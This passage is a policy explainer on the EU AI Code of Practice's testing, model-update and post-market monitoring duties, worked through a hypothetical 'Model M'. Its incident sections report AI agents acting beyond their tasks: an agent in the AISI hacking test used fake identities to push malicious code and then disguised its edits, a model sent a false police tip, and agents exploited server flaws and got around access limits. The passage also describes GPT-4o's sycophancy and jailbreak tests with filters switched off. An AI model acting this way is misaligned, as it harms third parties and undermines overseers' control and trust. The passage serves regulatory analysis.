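- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an explanation of how the provider decided to go ahead
- any information about major changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new training method that greatly improves capabilities

The provider can submit the description of the model, the test results, the sample outputs and any reports from outside evaluators up to three weeks after release. Until then, the AI Office may have the provider's conclusion without most of the evidence for it.

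The provider must complete the full assessment before release. The three-week extension applies only to the document, so the provider cannot use it to finish testing. If M's cyber tests were still running on 1 September, the provider could not properly justify the cyber risk in its interim report. It would have to postpone the release, even if it expected good results the following week.

### How long outside testing has lasted

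Outside evaluators have often had much less than 20 business days. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators had about a week with each of Anthropic's 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evaluators of Sonnet 4.5 included the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour.

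Both models came out before the Commission could enforce the rules. The figures also exclude the time Anthropic's own staff spent on testing, which could have been much longer. But a week is only a quarter of the period the Code describes as appropriate for most tests, and it is too short for outside evaluators to design many new ones.

A more recent case came closer. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates:

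| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access |
| 30 October | It delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | It receives updated versions that are candidates for release |
| 13 November | It delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

SecureBio had 15 business days from first access to final report, including six with the updated versions. That period was more adequate for SecureBio, which already had most of its tests, than it would be for a team that had to build them all.

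SecureBio's tests led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio asked the model to help someone get past the checks that DNA suppliers use to block dangerous orders. It switched off the separate filters OpenAI normally runs on such requests, to see whether the model would refuse by itself. Earlier models had refused every time with the filters off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused every request throughout.

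This is the Code's loop on a small scale, completed in less than three weeks. All the versions SecureBio tested shared the same checkpoint and differed only in their safeguards, so it made sense to keep the earlier capability results and repeat the safeguard tests. The last versions were release candidates, so they were probably very close to the model the public received. However, the improved result came from the same test that had revealed the weakness, which is the situation Barez warned about.

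OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, on the day of release, seven weeks after the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. A 20-business-day round of tests before that release would have had to start by 20 October, four business days before SecureBio received access. OpenAI's own teams may have started testing by then.

The amount of access evaluators have matters as well as the time. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. With "black-box" access, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its answers. "Grey-box" access lets them see some of its internal calculations and fine-tune it, and "white-box" access lets them examine and alter its internal workings. They suggest black-box access for minor updates and low-risk models, grey-box access for significantly more capable models, and white-box access for very large jumps in capability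 or when the decision to release depends on the results. The Code requires that evaluators have "adequate" access, including to internal calculations where appropriate, but the provider has to work out how much is adequate.

### The case for shorter tests

Charnock and colleagues explain why a provider might prefer a short testing period. A long one can delay a release and take up the time of staff who have to supervise the evaluators. Evaluators also need deeper access for some of the more thorough tests, and this access creates a security risk. For example, someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out parts of its design.

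Evaluators make a good case that more time improves the quality of testing. With three weeks or less, they usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. More time can help the provider too, because hurried tests can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the practical difficulties by giving evaluators accounts that expire automatically, keeping the model on their own servers, and appointing one person to coordinate the work.

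The objection that a model may change a great deal in 20 business days is harder to answer. If M's provider keeps training while outsiders test the 4 August version, the results may not apply to the model it releases on 1 September. If it stops training for four weeks, it loses time that a competitor could use. SecureBio's tests suggest a compromise: the provider finalises the underlying model early and changes only the safeguards during testing. This would not suit a provider that wanted to keep improving the model's abilities until release, but those late improvements most need testing.

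*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes tying the waiting period to one exact version of a model. The developer would give an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's parameters, and then wait a fixed number of days before using that version for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at ten calendar days and might rise to 90. The proposal concerns use inside a company, but the same method could show whether outsiders had tested the version that a provider released, since even a small change to the parameters produces a different hash.

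annawang would let an auditor waive the wait in an emergency, for instance if a harmful model was already causing damage and the developer had a corrected one ready. The Code has no emergency exception to the full assessment before a model's first release. A provider in that position would have to rely on earlier results that were still appropriate and concentrate its new tests on what had changed.

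## Which changes to a released model require a new full assessment?

After release, a signatory must carry out another full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the model's systemic risks. If the cause is a change the signatory chose to make, it must complete the assessment and update the Model Report before offering the change to customers.

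### What the signatory has to compare

Under Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's Code, a change requires a new full assessment if the signatory has reasonable grounds to think that the justification in its Model Report for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The signatory therefore has to compare each change with what it told the AI Office. It does not need proof that the risks have become unacceptable, and the new assessment may find that they are still acceptable for a different reason.

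Suppose Model M came out on 1 September 2027 as planned. It can solve hacking challenges that take an expert nine hours, which is above its provider's eight-hour risk tier. The provider accepted the cyber risk for two reasons. Testers got past the safeguards in only one of 100 attempts, and M could not operate websites by itself, so a criminal would still have to carry out much of an attack. A change that removes either reason would probably meet the test for a new full assessment.

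The Code gives five examples of grounds for an update:

| Ground in the Code | What it might mean for Model M |
|---|---|
| A condition that the signatory listed in the Model Report has come about | The report names "M can operate websites by itself" as such a condition, and M now can |
| The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more inference compute | The provider trains M on many more programming tasks |
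| The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed or will change materially | Electricity companies start using M in their control rooms |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | M helps someone break into a hospital network, but staff notice in time |
| Other developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate | Researchers find a much better way to bring out M's abilities |

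The Code does not define "materially". The better reading is that a change has to matter for systemic risk, because signatories must interpret the Code in light of its purpose and keep their work proportionate to the risk. Taken literally, the second example would cover any large gain in ability, even one unrelated to systemic risk, such as writing better poetry.

### Why the size of a change is a poor guide

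Some large engineering projects cannot affect the risk assessment much. M's provider could spend months moving M to different chips or rewriting the software that runs it, but if M still gives the same answers at a similar speed, its behaviour has not changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, classifies hardware changes of this kind as alterations that cannot substantially change a model's behaviour.

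Even a large gain in ability may leave the justification intact. Suppose the provider trains M to work in 30 more languages. M becomes far more useful, but the justification still holds if M is no better at hacking or biology and its safeguards also work in the new languages. The safety margin must also allow for some improvement after the assessment. If the provider showed in August that the risks would be acceptable even if M could complete 12-hour hacking challenges, its argument still holds when M improves from nine-hour challenges to ten-hour ones.

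Even a very small change can undermine a provider's reasons for accepting a risk. Suppose an engineer adjusts one setting in M's safety filter because it blocks too many harmless requests. M's parameters stay the same, but jailbreaks now succeed in six of 100 attempts instead of one. The provider's Framework allows at most two, so the provider loses one of its two reasons for accepting the cyber risk.

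A provider also cannot reliably predict from the amount of training how much a model's behaviour will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique for setting a limit in advance on the change that a given amount of fine-tuning will cause, and they doubted that one would appear soon. The provider therefore has to test the changed model, usually with a lighter-touch evaluation, before it can decide whether a full assessment is needed.

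Whether a change requires a new full assessment can also depend on how the Model Report is worded. If M's provider writes that M "cannot operate websites by itself", adding a tool that lets it do so plainly contradicts the report, but a provider that writes only that "M's affordances are limited" can argue that they still are. The Code discourages such vagueness by requiring a detailed justification and a list of the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The AI Office can check both when it first receives the report, before any dispute over a particular update.

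### Model M's new tool

In November 2027, M's provider wants to add a computer-use tool, which would let M see a screen, click and type. The provider did not test M with such a tool in August. With the tool, M could carry out much more of a cyberattack by itself, so the earlier justification for accepting its cyber risk no longer holds.

The Code's rule on deliberate changes applies. With a 20-business-day round of tests, and leaving public holidays aside, the latest dates for a launch on Monday 22 November are:

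| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 October 2027 | Start testing M with the tool |
| 19 November | Finish the tests, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and complete and confirm the updated Model Report |
| 22 November | Offer the tool to customers |
| 26 November | Last day to give the AI Office the updated report |

The provider can keep its August results on M's biological knowledge, because M's knowledge of viruses has not increased. But it has to reassess the biological risk, because M could now try to order materials from a supplier's website. The provider also has to test M for a new weakness, since M might follow instructions hidden in a web page instead of the user's.

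For an update, but not for a first release, the signatory has five business days after confirming the new report to send it to the AI Office. The office could therefore first see the assessment four days after customers get the tool.

M's provider could probably also use the 15-business-day extension, which would give it until 17 December to send the full report. The Code allows the delay "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model", which does not describe a new tool, but the same sentence expressly covers updates to reports. With or without the extension, the provider would have to finish the assessment and the updated report before the launch.

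The provider could have avoided most of this work in November by testing M with the tool in August. Testers in a full assessment must take into account any integrations the provider has planned or is considering. If the August assessment had covered the tool properly, the November launch would not undermine the justification. A quick test could confirm that the finished tool worked as the testers had assumed.

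The AI Act has a similar test for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. A change to one of these systems is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that this test is hard to apply to general-purpose models, which have no intended purpose.

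A change can also matter for a system but not for the model inside it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system designed for a lower-risk use and then repurposed for a high-risk one. Using a chatbot built on M to choose job candidates could create new duties for the system without undermining the case for M's safety.

### Later versions from the same pre-training run

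The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a later version from that run is not a new placing on the market, even if it has a new name. Measure 7.6 determines whether that version needs a full assessment before release.

Suppose M's provider uses another 4 × 10^25 FLOP, half of M's total computation, on reinforcement learning and releases the result in March 2028 as "M2". M2 would almost certainly be different enough to meet the test. It is less certain that a modest update, "M1.1", would. The provider could decide that September's justification still held and release M1.1 after a few quick tests, an option it did not have for M's first release.

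The provider should at least keep a record of its decision. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments so that they can show them to the AI Office on request, but they do not have to tell the AI Office each time they decide that an update needs no full assessment.

Two law firms read the guidelines' definition the same way. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the final guidelines with the consultation draft, under which a provider's changes to its own model could create a new one. Orrick concludes that under the final version, the original provider's later development is "never a new model". Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) adds that a new large pre-training run would create a new model. It also notes that the Commission had earlier planned to treat a provider's own modification as a distinct model if it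 used more than a third of the original training compute. M2 would have passed that threshold and needed a full assessment whatever its abilities.

Clifford Chance is more cautious than Orrick. It calls the guidelines' answers partial and recommends weighing all relevant documents when a case is unclear. Both firms were writing about the guidelines, and neither discusses what the definition means for assessments under the Code.

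The Commission's reading fits the Code's text better than the view that each important version of a model has its own placing on the market. The Code's glossary could support that view, because it lets "model" refer to a particular version "as the context requires". But the Code has a separate rule for deliberate changes to a model already on the market, and that rule would add little if every important version counted as a new placing.

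### Six cases

These are the likely answers for six changes that M's provider might consider:

| Change to Model M | New full assessment before release? |
|---|---|
| Computer-use tool | Yes, unless the last assessment covered it |
| Ten times as much inference compute | Yes, unless testers already gave M that much |
| New system prompt | Usually not |
| Distilled version | Yes, if it is a separate model with systemic risk; otherwise it depends on its abilities and safeguards |
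| Looser safeguards for vetted users | Usually yes |
| Run of small updates | Yes, once their combined effect is material |

**Inference compute.** Suppose customers can let M work on a problem for one hour and the provider wants to allow ten. If testers already gave M ten hours in August, their results cover the new limit. If they stopped at two hours, the provider has no direct evidence of M's abilities at ten hours, and extra computing time can improve those abilities a great deal. Even with good test results, the provider would need to reconsider the risk if it had relied on the one-hour limit to slow attackers down.

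The **system prompt** is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. A new prompt that makes M more formal should not affect the assessment, but one that removes an instruction to refuse hacking requests could affect it if the provider relied on that instruction.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg take a similar view on the related question of when changing a model makes a company its provider. They regard most new prompts as insubstantial changes, with exceptions such as an instruction to produce hate speech or deceive people. The Model Report must include the system prompt, so after a prompt change the AI Office's copy may be out of date until the next update.

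If the provider distills M by training a small model from scratch on M's answers, the small model has its own pre-training run, so it is probably a separate model. It needs a full assessment before its first release if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP or its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The provider would not need outside evaluators if the small model had no new risk scenarios, scored no higher than M on the relevant benchmarks, and had no other known difference that would materially increase the risk.

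If the provider instead makes a smaller version by removing some of M's parameters, the result is probably still the same model. It is likely to be less capable, but the provider should check that it still refuses dangerous requests. Some cases will fall between these two.

**Vetted users.** Suppose the provider wants to give 200 security companies a version of M that helps with hacking, so they can find flaws in their clients' software. M's abilities are the same, and the August tests should already have covered a version with few safeguards. But the provider accepted the cyber risk partly because the released version's safeguards worked. It now needs to justify the risk based on how well it checks applicants, what happens if someone steals an account, and how quickly it would notice misuse. It can reuse the capability results and concentrate on these questions.

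**Small updates.** Suppose each update increases the length of the hacking challenges M can solve by a quarter. Four updates take it from nine hours to 22:

| Version | Challenge length | Change from previous version | Change from assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed in August | 9 hours | – | – |
| Update 1 | 11 hours | +25% | +25% |
| Update 2 | 14 hours | +25% | +56% |
| Update 3 | 18 hours | +25% | +95% |
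| Update 4 | 22 hours | +25% | +144% |

The right version to compare each update with is the one from August, because the justification in the Model Report describes that version. This applies even though the provider might reasonably call each step minor. If the provider's argument holds only up to 12 hours, the second update already needs a full assessment.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a way to measure accumulated change. They would score both versions on several broad abilities and add up the differences, counting gains and losses alike. If each ability keeps moving in the same direction across successive updates, the total equals the sum of the steps, so splitting a change into small pieces does not hide it. They leave the threshold to policymakers. M's provider should look at hacking separately, because the total would rise just as much if M improved only at harmless tasks.

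### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Between May 2024 and early May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It expected the update of 24 and 25 April 2025 to be fairly subtle, but the new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

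OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

Automated tests of the update generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and none of the pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

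By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The EU's duties did not yet apply, and GPT-4o has since fallen under the grace period for older models, which runs until August 2027.

If the Code had applied, the update would have counted as a deliberate change to the model's propensities, but it is unclear whether it would have met the test. The Code describes harmful manipulation as strategic, which does not fit sycophancy well. Signatories must also consider risks to public mental health, and a model that encourages impulsive acts fits that category better. Whether the update met the test would have depended on how OpenAI had justified those risks in its Model Report.

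The Code's rule also has a practical problem, because a provider must rely on quicker tests to decide whether a full assessment is necessary. GPT-4o's results on those tests looked good. The open-ended testing in a full assessment might have revealed the model's sycophancy, but OpenAI's only reason to start one was its expert testers' unease. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the quantitative results look good. A signatory could similarly require in its Framework that doubts among expert testers lead to a closer look.

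Under the Code, a signatory must complete any necessary assessment before it makes a deliberate change available on the market. Even a small trial with ordinary customers in the EU probably counts as making the change available. If so, the signatory would have to finish the assessment before the trial and could not use the trial's results to decide whether to do one.

Restoring an earlier version should not normally require a new full assessment, because the existing Model Report covers that version. A provider can therefore withdraw a bad update immediately.

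### When another company changes the model

Another company that modifies M may become a provider itself. The Commission's indicative threshold for this is a third of the original training compute, or about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP for M.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of extra training data takes more computation on a larger model. It expects a modification above the threshold to change the systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen.

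M is so large that another company could use 2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, twice the amount at which the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk, and still stay below the threshold for becoming a provider. If the company does not know M's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and the same modification would make the company a provider.

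If a customer fine-tunes M through the provider's online service, the provider may count as the one modifying the model, because it controls the parameters. The change would then be part of M's lifecycle, and the provider would have to apply Measure 7.6.

Hacker and Holweg object that compute is a poor measure of risk. Even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly, and changes to tools, filters and system prompts may involve no training. They describe a company that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the company does not count as a provider, nobody has a duty under Article 55 to assess the more dangerous version. They were responding to the consultation draft, but the Commission's final guidelines kept the one-third threshold for companies that modify another provider's model.

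One proposal would keep the current threshold for modifications and add a "consequence scan", a short, structured review of what could go wrong. A company would become a provider if its modification crossed the threshold or if the scan revealed major risks. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive usually wouldn't make the company a provider, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency might.

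The main argument for the Commission's approach is that companies can apply it easily. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records can see that it is far below the threshold without hiring experts in biological weapons. Hacker and Holweg accept that full testing of every modification would be too much for many companies, so they propose a short scan. The scan would still require judgement about which risks are "major", and two companies could reach different conclusions about the same change.

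The guidelines partly allow for this concern, because the threshold is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly. The Commission could argue that a company became a provider by making a modification that used little compute but greatly changed the model. But a company that has stayed far below the threshold has little reason to look for such changes.

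The original provider has to deal with part of this risk in advance. Under the Code, its safeguards must be robust enough against attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, given how it distributes the model. If M's provider offered the parameters for download, it would have to assume that some people would fine-tune M to help with hacking, and decide before release whether that risk was acceptable.

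## What must a provider do after release if it has not changed the model?

A signatory to the European Commission's Code must monitor a released model for as long as it offers the model. If it learns something that materially undermines its case for accepting the risks, it must carry out another full assessment. It must also report serious incidents within days. Even if nothing goes wrong, it must update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months and review its Framework at least every 12 months.

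Suppose M's provider releases the model on 1 September 2027 and then leaves it alone, with no further training and no computer-use tool. Its calendar looks like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2027 | Release M, deliver the Model Report and start monitoring |
| 2 February 2028 | Latest start for a new 20-business-day round of tests |
| 1 March 2028 | Deliver the updated Model Report |
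| 1 September 2028 | Deliver the next update and complete the Framework review |

### What the provider has to monitor

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, post-market monitoring should show whether a systemic risk might no longer be acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The provider must also use its "best efforts" to collect information that improves its forecasts of when one of its models will reach the next risk tier.

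The Code lists 11 methods. A signatory must take them all into account but need not use them all. Several rely on reports from other people, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws). Others require the provider to look for evidence itself. It can search public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, analyse its own logs in ways that protect users' privacy, or read the model's hidden chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering).

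How much of a model's use a provider can see depends on how it distributes the model. If M runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can check requests and answers for patterns of misuse. If the provider offers M's parameters for download, it doesn't see the requests or answers and has to rely on public sources and what users tell it.

The monitoring must include how the model behaves in any products the provider itself builds on it. M's provider would have to monitor M in its own chatbot, but it would depend largely on a bank to learn how M behaves in a chatbot the bank had built. The Code sets no frequency for any of this monitoring and requires only that it be "appropriate".

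### Access for outside evaluators

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release. For each systemic risk, evaluators must have access to the most capable version on the market, the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought of both where they exist. This requirement does not apply if the model is at least about as safe as one that already counts as a safe reference.

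The version with few safeguards matters because a refusal can hide an ability, and one safeguard can hide a weakness in another. SecureBio noticed the weak refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra only because it had switched off OpenAI's filters. But a version like this would be valuable to a criminal, so the Code lets providers give fewer evaluators access to it and apply stricter security and stricter criteria, which they must publish.

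The provider may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, for example by suing them or closing their accounts. It also normally may not delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it. If an evaluator told M's provider about a weakness on 4 October 2027, the evaluator could usually publish from 15 November, ignoring public holidays. The provider can ask for longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

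These rules could make outside testing much more useful than when the provider picks a few testers just before a launch. However, the European Commission's Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are "adequate" or how soon after release they must get access.

### From a finding to a new full assessment

The same test applies to monitoring findings and model changes. A small finding may need only a closer look at one risk, but a finding that materially undermines the justification in the Model Report requires a full assessment.

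Suppose the evaluator's finding of 4 October is that jailbreaks now get past M's cyber safeguards in eight of 100 attempts, when the Framework allows at most two. The provider might respond as follows:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 October | The evaluator reports the weakness |
| 8 October | The provider reproduces the result and restricts M's help with hacking |
| 29 October | It finishes improving the safeguards |
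| 26 November | It finishes 20 business days of tests and confirms the updated report |
| 3 December | Last day to give the AI Office the report |

Only the last step has a fixed deadline, five business days after the provider confirms the report. For the earlier steps, under the Code, updates "should be completed within a reasonable amount of time" after the provider becomes aware of the grounds for one. In this example, the evaluator could publish the weakness more than two weeks before the AI Office received the new assessment.

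Eight weeks might well be reasonable for careful work, because in the meantime the provider must restrict or withdraw the model if the risks are no longer acceptable. The provider can also introduce better safeguards before it finishes the assessment. The rule that an assessment must come first applies when a deliberate change triggers the update, but here the evaluator's finding triggered it.

The weak point is that the deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware. M's provider could argue that it became aware only on 8 October, when it had confirmed the result, and a provider that never looked at its logs might not become aware at all. Inadequate monitoring would breach Measure 3.5, but the AI Office would have to show that the monitoring was inadequate, which is harder than showing that a provider missed a deadline.

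### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Code is much stricter when harm has already occurred. The provider must send a first report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable, within a set number of days. The clock starts when the provider learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
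|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers the basic facts, including when the incident happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and how the provider has responded. An analysis of the root cause can follow. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and must send a final report within 60 days after that.

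Suppose criminals use M to break into a hospital's network on 10 January 2028, and M's provider discovers the connection on 20 January. Its first report is due on 25 January and its first update by 22 February. If it resolves the incident on 31 March, the final report is due by 30 May. An incident is resolved only when the provider has repaired the harm where possible and assessed and reduced the related systemic risks, so restoring the hospital's files would not be enough.

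The same incident can also require a new full assessment of M, but the only deadline for that assessment is the "reasonable" one. The AI Office would learn of the break-in by 25 January, but it would not know when to expect the provider's new case for M's safety.

A near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but did not, has no reporting deadline. If the hospital's staff had stopped the criminals in time, the provider would still have to consider whether the attempt undermined its justification. The same would apply if the near miss had involved a similar model from another company. The AI Office might learn of the near miss only from an updated Model Report, or from a later serious incident report, which must include any connected pattern of near misses.

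There is a case for treating near misses more leniently, because criminals constantly try to misuse popular models and a separate report on every failed attempt would overwhelm the AI Office. But a near miss can reveal as much about a model as a disaster, because the difference between them may be luck.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking challenge in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

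The most serious case was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code.

The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI published its report on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI then needed about two months to tighten its controls before resuming most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating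 dangerous capabilities* (2026).

This was most likely a near miss under the Code. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm, and it calls the event a "serious incident" only in the ordinary sense of the words. The Code's reporting deadline applies when the model's involvement has led to a serious cybersecurity breach, and this attack failed. A strict reader could still argue that the attempt was enough, because the Code includes cyberattacks in that category. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had spread to users, Anthropic would have had five days to report after learning of the model's role.

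AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Post-market monitoring should catch this kind of outdated assumption. AISI had also misconfigured some tasks so that they seemed impossible to solve within the rules. This may have encouraged the misbehaviour, but agents also misbehaved in some properly configured runs.

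### The false police tip and other actions on real websites

The second case took much longer to come to light. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running a test in which it had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form suggesting it might have information about one of them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

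Anthropic discovered the fake tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The site had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the incident on 9 October, along with other cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In some cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others it got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, or used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its own web tool. Anthropic said the impact was minimal.

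The false tip was not a serious incident and probably not a near miss. At worst, police might have wasted time or suspected an innocent person. The Code's fundamental rights category concerns obligations under EU law, which do not bind the Philadelphia police. The argument for a near miss would be stronger if the tip had gone to police in Lyon. The Code would apply only if Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, counts as a model with systemic risk.

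Running commands on someone else's server is closer to a cybersecurity breach. With minimal impact, such a case is unlikely to be serious, but it could be a near miss if the server held sensitive data or controlled something important. Anthropic withheld the details to protect the organisations involved, so outsiders cannot classify these cases confidently.

Some earlier incidents fit the five-day category better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic missed one of the four cases, from January 2026, in its first search of its records and found it only in August. It then widened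 the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

The dates show where most of the time went:

| Case | Model's actions | Discovery | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July | 4 August |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 9 October |
| Unauthorised access by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | 9 September |

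AISI found the problem within three days of the first action. The police tip went unnoticed for 72 days and the January case for at least six months. Both took much longer to discover than to publish after discovery. The Code's incident deadlines would not have sped up discovery, because they start only when the provider becomes aware of an incident. Better monitoring would have, and AISI had the advantage of a security team watching its network traffic.

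These incidents are imperfect evidence about post-market monitoring, because all of them happened in tests and some involved versions that were not on the market. These delays may be shorter than those after a release, since a company should find it easier to notice what its model does in its own tests than what millions of customers do with it. But a customer or victim may complain, which can alert a provider sooner than its own search would.

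### What regulators can see of biological risks

Unlike a failed hacking attempt, which often leaves traces that others can find, biological misuse may leave none until it is too late. Regulators therefore depend more on what the provider notices and passes on. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, concludes that there is limited visibility into how providers monitor biological risks, escalate findings internally and respond to them, before and after release.

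The report, by experts in AI safety, governance and biosecurity, also finds that companies use different methods, baselines and formats, which makes their results hard to compare. Companies have mainly tested the standard public version of a model. They have paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a version with different safeguards or abilities.

Suppose M's provider notices that one account has spent a week asking how to make a virus spread more easily. The Code requires the provider to assign responsibility for managing risks and responding to serious incidents, but it does not say how quickly an analyst must tell a senior manager about a suspicious account, or what the manager must do. Two signatories could handle similar accounts very differently, and the AI Office might never hear of it.

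GovAI makes nine recommendations. One priority is for providers to set up processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release. Another is for them to link each capability threshold to a specific response, so that they have decided what to do before they find a problem. Providers could adopt much of this under the current Code, but some recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

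### The six-month update

The scheduled duties are meant to catch problems that monitoring misses. If a model is among a signatory's most capable models on the market, the signatory must give the AI Office an updated Model Report, based on a full assessment, at least every six months.

M's first report reached the AI Office on 1 September 2027, so the next is due by 1 March 2028. On the most natural reading of the Code, an update in between starts a new six-month period. If the jailbreak finding had led to an updated report on 3 December, the next would be due by 3 June. The 15-business-day extension would be hard to justify for a routine update, because the extension is meant to make it easier to place a model on the market.

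If M has not changed, its provider may be able to reuse most of the August assessment and do little new testing. It would still have to review changes outside the model, such as new kinds of attack, better test methods and changes in who uses M.

A six-month interval is not very demanding. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months under its voluntary policy, although those reports need not follow the Code's rules for a full assessment.

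### Three exceptions, applied to Model M

The European Commission's Code allows a signatory to skip the six-month update in three situations:

| Exception | Does it excuse M's provider on 1 March 2028? |
|---|---|
| The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report | Possibly, since the provider has left M alone |
| The signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month | Yes, if the release date is before 1 April |
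| The model is similarly safe or safer than a safe reference model for every systemic risk | Probably not, since M is the provider's most capable model |

M's parameters are the same as in September, but its capabilities may not be. Users may have found ways to get more out of it, and the Code describes elicitation as work to "enhance" a model's capabilities. M's affordances may also have changed if customers have connected it to new tools. The exception lacks the word "materially", which appears in the rule on when changes require an update, so read strictly, it would rarely cover a popular model.

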